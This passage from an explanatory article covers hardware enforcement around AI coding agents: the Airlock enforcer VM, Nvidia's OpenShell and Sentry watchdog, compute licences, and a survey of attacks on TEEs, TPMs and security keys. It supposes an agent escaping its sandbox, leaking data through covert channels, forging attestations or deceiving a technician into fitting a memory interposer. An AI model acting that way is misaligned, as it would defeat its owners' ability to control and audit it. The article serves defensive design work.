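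2. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the hashes match the VMs that are actually running.
3. It creates a region of memory that only these two VMs can access.
4. It removes any memory that the agent's VM shares with the host and blocks new sharing.
5. It adds the channel policy to the Airlock VM's measurements, so that a remote party can check the pairing through attestation.

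Nobody can change a channel policy after the firmware has accepted it. If the host starts an altered Airlock VM, its hash does not match, so the firmware does not connect it to the agent, and the agent cannot reach the outside. The rules about what the agent may do are separate, and the owner can still change them while the agent runs.

The VMs also have to alert each other when new data is waiting. These alerts normally go through the host, which could forge or suppress them. Abdollahi and colleagues added a firmware call that delivers the alerts directly, cutting the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds.

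*Airlock* assumes that policies and credentials arrive over an authenticated path and leaves the design of that path to others. In the running example, the owner's signed approval would go to the Airlock VM, which would verify it and then allow the write. The agent could request the change but has no interface for making the change itself.

### A web request through Airlock

Suppose the policy lets the coding agent read from the repository's server, and the agent wants to fetch a bug report.

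1. The agent's program opens a connection. The access token it holds is a fake.
2. The broker, a small program in the agent's VM, intercepts the call and passes it to the supervisor through the socket device.
3. The supervisor checks the destination and the HTTP method, which shows whether the request is meant to read or to write.
4. The Airlock VM records the connection in an external ledger and waits for a receipt.
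5. The supervisor replaces the fake token with the real one and sends the request from the Airlock VM's own network card.
6. The response returns through the supervisor.

If the agent tries to write instead, the supervisor refuses at the third step. Removing the broker would not help the agent, because the supervisor treats everything that arrives through the socket device as an untrusted request.

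The agent could still see the real token if the server repeated it in a response, for example on a page that displays the request's headers. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest using credentials that are useless when copied, such as tokens tied to one connection.

Keeping the credentials in the Airlock VM also limits the damage if the agent finds an unguarded route to the network. The agent could then contact the repository's server, but it would have only the fake token unless someone had left a real one among its files.

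### A file write through Airlock

Now suppose the agent edits `login.py` in its private copy of the code.

1. The agent's program asks to open the file for writing. The sandbox's own rules, which the kernel of the agent's VM enforces, apply first.
2. The kernel turns the call into a request to the file-system device.
3. The Airlock VM looks up the path inside the directory it shares with the agent, and it does not follow links that lead out of that directory.
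4. A policy engine checks the request against several layers of rules. Every layer that applies to the sender has to allow it.
5. The Airlock VM opens the file. The agent's kernel may hold the new text in memory for a while before it sends it to be stored.
6. The ledger service summarises all the writes to the open file in a single record.

Some of the layers load before the agent's VM starts. When the supervisor launches a sandbox, it adds the owner's file policy as further layers, which can only narrow the earlier ones.

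The fourth step is weak because it relies on the kernel of the agent's VM to supply the number that identifies the user account behind each request. An agent that controlled the kernel could presumably send a request with the administrator's number. The layers for the sandbox's account would then not apply, and only the rules for the administrator's account would limit the request. The owner should therefore put firm limits in the layers that load first, and keep the policy file and the approver list out of the shared directory.

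### A log that outlasts the enforcer

The Airlock VM chains its log records with hashes, much as a TPM extends a register, and sends them to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An attacker who takes over the Airlock VM can write false records from then on but cannot rewrite those already in the ledger.

The Airlock VM sends file records in batches, every two seconds by default, so a successful attacker could suppress the last few seconds of file activity. New HTTPS connections must wait for the ledger, because nobody can recall data once it has left the machine. The service also writes a record every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

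The ledger records each policy that the Airlock VM loads, along with the policy's hash. An auditor can then check which policy was in force when the agent first wrote to the repository, and whether the owner had signed it. But the owner also has to trust Microsoft's ledger service.

### What Airlock costs

No commercial processor with CCA was available when Abdollahi and colleagues did this work, so they measured performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost board, using software that imitates the CCA hardware. They ran 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a set of everyday jobs for agents, six times in each configuration. The baseline was ordinary OpenShell with all its parts in one confidential VM.

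| Mean time per task | One VM | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the AI model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Local system time | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Total | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |

Local system time rose by 33%, but users would notice only about a 7% increase, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The ledger brought the total to 95.0 seconds. A task opened 14.6 new HTTPS connections on average, and each waited about a quarter of a second for its receipt.

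These averages are imprecise because an agent can take a different number of steps each time it does the same task. The disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock because the agent happened to need fewer steps. The baseline also had all three processor cores in one VM, while Airlock gave two to the agent and one to the enforcer. The researchers did not check whether the agents' answers were correct.

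Tests of individual operations showed larger slowdowns. Throughput over the socket device was 51 to 70% lower than over an ordinary connection inside one VM. The slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, still exceeded the 2.5 that the board's network port can carry, so the loss would matter more on a server with a faster connection. Most file operations slowed by 14% or less, but writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue took 2.5 times as long, which could affect an agent that works with a database.

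Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overheads on real CCA hardware, because it should let some signals reach a VM without going through the host.

### What Airlock leaves out

The experiments measured Airlock's speed but didn't test its resistance to attack. The case for its security is based on an analysis of its design, and the test board lacks the hardware that would enforce the isolation. Airlock still needs to be tested against attacks on a real CCA processor.

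The design also falls short of Anderson's requirement that the enforcer be small enough to analyse completely. Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code, which a determined team could review. But the trusted computing base also includes the Airlock VM's entire Linux kernel, which has millions of lines. Anderson considered even GCOS III, a much smaller operating system, far too large to verify.

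Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service, flaws in the processor's own protection, and misuse of services that the policy permits from their threat model. For example, if the policy lets the agent post to an issue tracker, Airlock forwards the post even when it can start an automated job with write access.

Some covert channels also remain. A covert channel carries information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of an operation. The agent's VM still has to involve the host when it reads certain device settings, and an agent working with a malicious host could encode data in the values or timing of those accesses. This could leak the repository's contents, but it would not give the agent write access, because the real credential is in the Airlock VM.

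CCA also doesn't protect stored data, so a malicious host could restore an old copy of the Airlock VM's disk containing an old policy. The researchers have prototyped a remedy using ShieldFS, a file system that registers each new state of the disk with an outside service and can therefore detect an old one.

### OpenShell and Sentry

Nvidia's design puts the second barrier on a separate device instead of a second VM. On 28 September 2026, the company announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a hardware watchdog called Sentry. In October, it followed with a reference architecture, a blueprint for building complete systems. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, AI models run on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, agents and OpenShell on its Vera processors, and Sentry on its BlueField-4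 DPUs.

OpenShell is finished software that anyone can download. Its supervisor checks outgoing requests, and its sandbox uses Linux kernel features to restrict files and processes. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* notes that these restrictions stay in place when the agent runs its own code, starts other programs or creates more agents. OpenShell in its ordinary form therefore works well against a software-only adversary, but it depends on the kernel.

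Sentry is meant to keep working if that kernel is compromised, because an agent that controls the host does not control the DPU. According to Help Net Security, the DPU sits on the path between the agent and its AI model in one of Nvidia's system designs. Sentry is optional, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, and an owner without a supported DPU gets only the software.

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* explains that Sentry analyses the traffic between agents, models and outside services, and can take an agent's identity and permissions into account. The operator can add specialised AI models that look for unusual behaviour. If Sentry detects a violation, it can block access to a resource or cut off the agent's communication.

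The path to the model is a useful place for a watchdog because an agent can't plan its next step without the model. But cutting that path doesn't stop a script that is already running, which could still write to the repository's server, so the DPU has to control the agent's other connections too.

This is harder than it sounds because an AI server usually has two networks. One connects the server to users and applications, and the other connects its accelerators, the chips that run AI models, to those in other servers. Cloud providers already manage the first network through DPUs. But software on the host has traditionally configured the network adapters on the second, so an agent that took over the host could change their settings.

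Nvidia's BlueField Astra design addresses this by linking the DPU directly to the adapters on the second network, so that the DPU controls all network traffic in and out of the server. Administrators send their rules through a separate port, and the adapters enforce them. The host's operating system can't change the rules, but anyone who can reach that port can, so an agent that helps run the data centre's network must not have access to it.

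Encryption limits how specific the DPU's rules can be. Reading and writing usually go to the same server over the same kind of encrypted connection. Unless the DPU can decrypt the traffic, it can identify the destination but not whether a request reads or writes. It can block the repository's server completely, or allow connections only from the supervisor, but it cannot allow reading and refuse writing. If the agent has taken over the host, including OpenShell's supervisor, the DPU may be unable to enforce the most important rule in the running example.

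### Watching the host's memory

A DPU can also look for signs that the host has been compromised. DOCA Argus, another Nvidia product for these DPUs, reads parts of the host's memory without using any software on the host. Nvidia says Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel and uses a map of that version to find the lists of running programs, open files and network connections. It compares these with what the operator expects and can raise an alarm if, for example, a program's hash is wrong or a command line opens unexpectedly.

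An adversary who controls the kernel also controls what is in this memory, so Nvidia's description of it as the authoritative source of truth about the system is too strong in that case. A modified kernel could keep a harmless-looking list where Argus expects to find one and use a different list. Argus makes it harder for an adversary to hide, but not impossible.

Argus also relies on the fact that programs started from the same image usually behave alike. That approach suits a web server better than a coding agent, which opens command lines and runs new programs as part of its job. A strict profile of the agent's normal behavior would raise frequent false alarms, and loosening it to avoid them could let an attack go undetected.

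### How far to trust the vendor's figures

Outside engineers can examine Sentry's placement and the DPU's separation from the host, because both are documented in the design. But the best-known claim about Sentry's performance, that it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, comes from Nvidia, according to Biometric Update and the other outlets.

Even if the figure is accurate, its usefulness depends on when the timing starts. Nvidia says its DPUs can enforce network rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. At that speed, 500 megabytes can leave the server in 5 milliseconds. A write to the repository needs only a few kilobytes, so it could go through before the quarantine begins. A quarantine that begins after the first forbidden write can stop only later ones, so to prevent the first, the DPU has to hold each request until it has checked it.

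Nvidia also told Reuters that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, according to Digital Trends. This is plausible, since the agents had to escape a restricted environment and use stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's systems, and OpenShell blocks connections that its policy does not list. But the attack began with a path that OpenAI had unintentionally left open, so the platform would have helped only if its policy did not contain the same mistake.

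Nvidia's experiment with the protected GitHub repository tested OpenShell's review of proposed rules, not Sentry's reaction to an escaped agent, so it does not settle the question either. In a convincing test, an outside team with full control of the host would count how many forbidden writes reached the repository before Sentry acted, and how often Sentry stopped an agent that was doing its job.

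Help Net Security reports that Nvidia says running Sentry on the DPU can let a system support up to 20% more agents, and that a connection with ServiceNow's software lets a business revoke an agent's access within seconds. Moving security work off the main processor could well make room for more agents, but the gain would depend on how much of that work the processor was doing before.

### One company for the agent and its watchdog

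A customer who adopts the whole architecture buys the model's accelerators, the agent's processor, the watchdog and most of the software between them from Nvidia. A good technical reason for this is that BlueField Astra depends on a direct link between the DPU and the network adapters, which is easier to build when one company designs both.

The drawback is that the two barriers may fail together. An attacker who steals a key that Nvidia uses to sign firmware, or finds a bug in code that several of its products share, might be able to take over the agent's machine and the DPU in the same way. Attestation would be little help, because the same manufacturer vouches for both. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in customers running as many agents as possible, so it may not be the best judge of how often Sentry should stop them.

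The code for Nvidia's OpenShell is public and can run on Arm and Intel processors. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source software, has had a page for OpenShell among its projects since 10 November 2026, which may bring in reviewers from other companies. Sentry, however, still needs a BlueField DPU. Customers set their own policies for Sentry, so Nvidia doesn't decide what an agent may do.

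The write key gives the owner a barrier that does not depend on Nvidia, because the repository's server and the security chip that holds the key can come from other companies. An attacker who defeated both OpenShell and Sentry would then still need a signature that no Nvidia product can produce.

### Licences inside the accelerator

The accelerator can also act as a control point. Under a scheme called offline licensing, it works only while it has a valid licence.

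1. A regulator or manufacturer signs a licence that names one chip and allows it a certain number of operations.
2. The chip verifies the signature and confirms that nobody has used the licence before.
3. It counts its operations and stops, or slows down, when the allowance runs out.

In 2024, James Petrie proposed a version that manufacturers could add to some existing accelerators through a firmware update. The chips would need to verify their firmware, block rollback to older versions and store the count securely. Intel has already used the basic technique commercially for a different purpose, selling server processors with extra features that stay off until the customer buys and installs a licence.

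The 2025 proposal *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, would put a second processor beside the accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would monitor how the accelerator is used and apply rules that the parties to an agreement could inspect and update. The rules might limit the computing power used to train a model, or allow a model to run only under agreed conditions. The proposal is a design for future hardware.

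Both schemes control computing power, which is a poor substitute for controlling individual actions. Suppose a model uses 200 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word) and needs 200 tokens to write a request that changes the repository. The request takes 4 × 10¹³ operations. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second can produce it in 0.04 seconds, and can produce more than two million such requests in a day. Any licence that permits enough computation for useful work therefore also permits enough for a forbidden write.

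The accelerator also lacks the information needed to enforce the policy. It multiplies large tables of numbers, and the calculations look much the same whether the model is writing a test or a request to change the main branch. Even a guarantee processor that could read the model's output could not determine whether the owner had approved the request, unless somebody connected it to the approval system.

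Such a processor could support an enforcer indirectly by refusing to run a model unless attestation shows that the right enforcer is in place. This would make it harder to run the coding agent without any controls. The enforcer would still decide whether to allow each write.

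## How the hardware itself has been broken

All of these designs depend on chips working as their makers describe, but researchers have repeatedly found chips that do not. Some attacks need only software, so an agent that has taken over a machine could use them, while others need a person to open the machine or hold the device.

### Probes between a processor and its memory

A processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the memory chips, so tapping the wires between them should reveal nothing useful. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

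The Battering RAM attack uses an interposer developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros. When a switch is flipped, it redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replace it with older data. The attack works on servers with older DDR4 memory against Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines.

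WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads encrypted memory. It exploits Intel's deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel explains that when there are few possible values, an observer can build a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data. Suppose the policy enforcer stores each decision in the same memory location as "allow" or "refuse", which encrypt to 4F and A2. An observer who sees 4F just before a successful write can recognise every later approval without knowing the encryption key. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap team used this weakness to extract a key that signs SGX attestations.

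Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for current DDR5 memory that uses second-hand parts and costs under $1,000. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, but the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

TEE.fail also works against AMD's Zen 5 server processors, which hide a confidential VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor. This stops software from reading the ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from such a VM even though its cryptographic code was written to take the same time for every key.

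In September 2026, another team disclosed DDRop, an attack that silently discards data on its way to memory, so the processor keeps reading the old data as if it were current. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that the interposer costs under $200 and that the attack works against Intel and AMD. In principle, the attack could keep an old policy in use without any change to the disk. If the enforcer replaces version 8 in memory with version 9 and the interposer discards the change, the enforcer may keep applying version 8 although the TPM's counter has reached 9.

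### What a stolen attestation key can do

Someone who steals the repository credential can write to one repository until the owner revokes the credential. A stolen attestation key is much worse, because its holder can forge proof that software ran on genuine hardware.

On Intel's servers, one Intel-signed program certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted that program's key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. They could then certify new attestation keys and sign any report they liked, on any computer.

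Suppose a service releases the repository credential only to the right enforcer. The attacker writes a report with the genuine enforcer's hash, the approved policy's hash, the service's fresh nonce, and a public key to which the attacker holds the private key. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to Intel, the nonce is new, and the measurements match. The service encrypts the credential with the attacker's public key and sends it, even though no enforcer is running.

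The attacker can repeat this with every service that accepts reports from that machine, and can obtain secrets created after the key was stolen.

Chuang and colleagues tested the consequences on real systems. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. BuilderNet is part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure and processes millions of dollars each month. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software with no TEE protection, by presenting the attestation of an Nvidia accelerator in a different computer as their own.

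A system can also fail without a forged attestation. The computers that run Secret, a blockchain network that promises private computation, all share one master key. Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to extract one computer's private key from its TEE, which gave them the master key and with it the whole network's confidential data.

### Attacks by software on the host

An agent can't fit an interposer, but several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need only control of the host.

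*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that redirects messages between parts of the processor, so that its security processor sets up the confidential VM's protection wrongly without detecting the error. The host can then read and change the VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeds every time.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, shows how a host can manipulate the stack pointer of a program running inside a VM. The stack pointer tracks where the program keeps its working data and the place it should return to. By moving it, the host can change what the program does next without decrypting the VM's memory. A host might use this to make the enforcer skip its check. SecurityWeek considers real attacks of this kind unlikely.

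Two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November 2026. According to The Hacker News, both let a malicious hypervisor read a confidential VM's data. Mior also lets it alter that data and fake attestations, but the attacker must control the server's BIOS (its startup firmware) as well.

An attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors undermines the usual remedy of updating the firmware. AMD had tied each chip's attestation key to its firmware version so that a verifier could tell an updated machine from a vulnerable one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software alone can extract the secret seed behind those keys. An attacker with the seed can presumably calculate the key for a firmware version that the chip is not running, so a report of updated firmware proves very little.

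EntrySign, which Google's researchers detailed in March 2025, is a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The processors should accept only microcode that AMD has signed. Openwall (2025) traces the flaw to the signature check's use of CMAC, a function for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key. Unlike a hash, CMAC lets anyone who knows the key find two inputs with the same result. An attacker can therefore construct different microcode that fits a genuine signature. The severity rating that Openwall reproduces assumes the attacker has local access with high privileges.

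Whether an agent could obtain such privileges depends on where it runs. An agent that takes over the kernel on the owner's own server may already control the host. On a rented virtual machine, it would control only the virtual machine. To control the host, it would also have to break out into the hypervisor or work with someone who runs the hypervisor.

### Forged reports and leaked keys from TPMs

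In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws in its reference code, which TPM makers base their own code on. Its *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes one of them. When a certification authority issues a certificate for an attestation key, it encrypts the certificate so that only the right TPM can decrypt it. An attacker who times the TPM's responses to many requests can decrypt the certificate and use it for a key outside the TPM.

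In the measured-boot example, the register held 35 after the agent edited the policy, and the agent could not restore 11. With a falsified attestation key, it can instead sign a quote that contains 11 while the register still holds 35.

The flaw also exposes private keys imported into the TPM, which is another reason to create the write key inside the chip. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) notes that exploiting either flaw requires privileged access to the TPM's commands. An agent in an ordinary user account would normally lack that access.

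Such an agent may be able to exploit an older flaw. *TPMScan* (2024) reports that anyone can calculate a private key from certain versions of Intel's firmware TPM using only nine signatures made with that key, without taking any measurements of the chip. Signatures are not secret, so if the write key came from an affected TPM, an agent that could read nine signed grants in a log might be able to recover it.

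Physical access makes other attacks possible. Cyberedio's *Practical Side-Channel Key Extraction From a TPM*, the description of a talk by Roman Korkikian, claims that about $2,000 of equipment can extract a private key from a commercial TPM by measuring its power use, without leaving a trace. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) records what sounds like a similar flaw, but rates its severity low, at 3.8 out of 10, because the attacker must be physically present.

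*Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) argues that separate TPM chips are inherently insecure for measured boot. These chips receive measurements over an external connection that someone who opens the machine could tamper with. A firmware TPM runs inside the processor package, so it avoids that connection, but it depends on the processor maker's firmware. AMD confirmed that the August flaws affect its firmware TPM.

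### EUCLEAK and cloned security keys

Approvers' devices can leak their keys too. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw in the cryptographic code of Infineon's secure elements, including those in older YubiKeys. The time taken by one step in creating a signature depends on secret data, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions reveal the difference. An attacker who records these emissions can calculate the private key.

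According to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), the flaw affects YubiKey 5 devices with firmware before 5.7.0 and Yubico's small HSM, the YubiHSM 2, before version 2.4.0. Because the attack requires physical access and expensive equipment, Roche's company NinjaLab still considers logging in with an affected YubiKey safer than logging in without a security key.

The risk is greater for someone who approves an agent's permissions, because even a single approver's key may be worth the effort of attacking. An attacker who borrows the approver's YubiKey and copies its private key can then approve requests without the device. Software using the copied key can set the user-presence and user-verification flags without a touch or a PIN. If the approver keeps using the original, the signature counter may eventually reveal the copy.

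### The attacks by level of adversary

| Adversary | Attack | What it takes | What the owner loses | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Nine-signature leak in some Intel firmware TPMs | Nine signatures | Secrecy of the TPM's signing key | Firmware update, which does not protect old keys |
| Host-controlling | August 2026 TPM flaws | Privileged access to the TPM | Trustworthy attestation, secrecy of imported keys | Firmware updates and new attestation keys |
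| Host-controlling | EntrySign | Administrator's control of the machine | Assurance that the processor runs only AMD's microcode | BIOS and microcode updates |
| Host-controlling | Fabricked, StackWarp, Mior, Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor, and for Mior the BIOS | Isolation of confidential VMs; with Fabricked and Mior, trustworthy attestation too | Firmware for Mior, microcode for Skyfall, an advisory for StackWarp |
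| Physical | Battering RAM, DDRop | Brief access and an interposer for under €50 or $200 | Integrity of a TEE's memory | Physical attacks excluded from the threat model |
| Physical | TEE.fail | Access, control of the kernel, and under $1,000 | Secrecy of a TEE's memory; on Intel, trustworthy attestation too | Physical attacks excluded from the threat model |
| Physical | EUCLEAK | Possession of the device and expensive equipment | Secrecy of an approver's key | Corrected firmware |

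An agent that controls the host could carry out TEE.fail or DDRop with help from a person who has physical access to the machine. That person might be a technician whom the agent has deceived or paid, or an attacker who has hijacked the agent. The physical work can be short enough to fit into a maintenance visit.

### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel did not list Battering RAM or WireTap in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because it had stated in 2021 that its memory encryption offers limited protection against people with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD plans no fixes for either kind of interposer, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

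Stronger memory protection is harder to scale. To detect old data that has been replayed, a processor has to track the latest state of every block of memory, which takes more storage and time as the memory grows. The first version of SGX, for personal computers, guarded against altered and replayed memory but covered only up to 512 megabytes. Intel moved to simpler encryption to cover a terabyte on servers.

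Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a locked data centre, where few people can open a server and cameras may record those who do. But those people work for the cloud provider, so the customer must still trust the provider to keep its staff and visitors away from the memory slots, even though a confidential VM is meant to make trusting the provider unnecessary.

It is poorly suited to a machine that a stranger controls. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation. The operator can take their time opening the machine and may earn money by cheating. The coding agent's owner faces the same problem if the enforcer runs on a cheap server rented from an unknown seller, or in a shop's back room.

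Vendors also exclude some software attacks. In *TDXRay*, AMD responds to research on how a host can watch a confidential VM's pattern of memory accesses. AMD considers such techniques known and out of scope, and advises developers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. The developer of an enforcer therefore has to read the threat model as carefully as the list of features.

### Trusting the manufacturer and the supply chain

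A signature check on firmware limits changes to whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key. The EntrySign vulnerability let outsiders produce microcode that AMD processors accepted, much as if they had stolen AMD's key. Someone who misused the key Intel uses to certify its chips could forge attestations without an interposer. The hardware's owner can't audit how either company stores these keys.

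The company that sells a security device may not have made the part that fails. YubiKey buyers, for example, relied on Infineon for the chip inside. Infineon's chips are also in electronic passports and hardware wallets, though NinjaLab had not tested the EUCLEAK attack on those. Secure elements undergo some of the strictest evaluations in the industry, but these did not catch the flaw that EUCLEAK exploits.

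Shared code spreads a flaw even more widely. On 12 August 2026, the CERT Coordination Center listed 37 organisations in its note on the TPM flaws. AMD and Intel were affected, four others were not, and the status of the other 31 was unknown. One of the four was libtpms, open-source software for virtual TPMs. Its usual version does not have the timing flaw because it uses another library's decryption code instead of the Trusted Computing Group's.

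An attacker can also tamper with a machine before it reaches its owner. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* lists inserting the attack hardware in the supply chain as an alternative to breaking into a data centre. An owner can reduce this risk by buying directly from the maker and inspecting the memory slots on delivery. An agent that handles purchasing should not choose the supplier of the server that will run its own enforcer.

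### Updating the firmware and replacing the keys

Firmware updates can fix many of these flaws, but slowly. For EntrySign, AMD (2025) lists corrected firmware from December 2024 for some embedded processors, but only a target date of May 2025 for another. Ubuntu says that its own microcode update does not fix the underlying flaw and that a full repair requires a BIOS upgrade from the machine's maker. AMD's firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public.

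The verifier should refuse to release credentials to any machine that lacks the update. Keys may also have leaked before the update, and the Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends revoking all attestation keys after the TPM update and issuing new certificates. If a TPM can't be fixed, the verifier can set a deadline too short for the attack to finish. In the nine-signature leak, old signatures still reveal the old key, so the owner has to create a new write key and make the repository's server reject the old one.

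*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) confirms that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable to EUCLEAK. Users cannot update the firmware on an older YubiKey, so an approver who has one should enrol a new key and then remove the old one from the approver list. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot repair its memory encryption with new microcode either. Intel's optional integrity mode, available on recent server processors, can help against attacks like Battering RAM.

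### Custody, different vendors and divided authority

Current processors can't be patched against the interposer attacks, so verifiers have started to check where a machine is. An attestation can identify the individual chip, and a verifier can accept only chips known to be in a secure building. A key stolen from a server anywhere else is then useless. Intel suggests that platform owners use their certificates to show which machines they control, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a confidential VM runs in a trusted data centre. Neither approach protects against a thief who works in that data centre.

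A quorum is safer with devices of different makes, because the calculation of its security is valid only if approvers fail independently. If A and B both had older YubiKeys, the same equipment and skills could copy both keys. Two brands may contain the same secure element, so the owner should compare the chips and cryptographic code inside the devices. For TEEs, using a second vendor helps against Fabricked, which is specific to AMD, but not against DDRop, which works on both Intel and AMD because both left out the same protection.

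It also helps to design the system so that no single broken part gives the attacker everything. For example, the repository's server could require the chained approval described earlier, where A signs the grant and the TPM uses the write key only after both A and B approve.

| Broken part | What the attacker gains | What still prevents a write |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer's attestation | The enforcer's repository credential | The server also requires a grant signed with the write key |
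| The TPM that holds the write key | A valid write-key signature on any grant | The server also requires A's signature |
| A's security key | A's signature and approval | The TPM also requires B's approval |

An attacker who has both the write key and A's key can write to the repository, because only the TPM checks B's approval. If the server checked B's signature itself, the attacker would need B's key too.

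For this to work, the write key and the enforcer must also be on physically separate hardware. A firmware TPM and a confidential VM on the same AMD processor both depend on AMD's firmware, so one flaw in it could expose both the write key and the enforcer. Keeping the write key in an HSM from another maker, in a different locked room, would force an attacker to find a second flaw and get into a second room.
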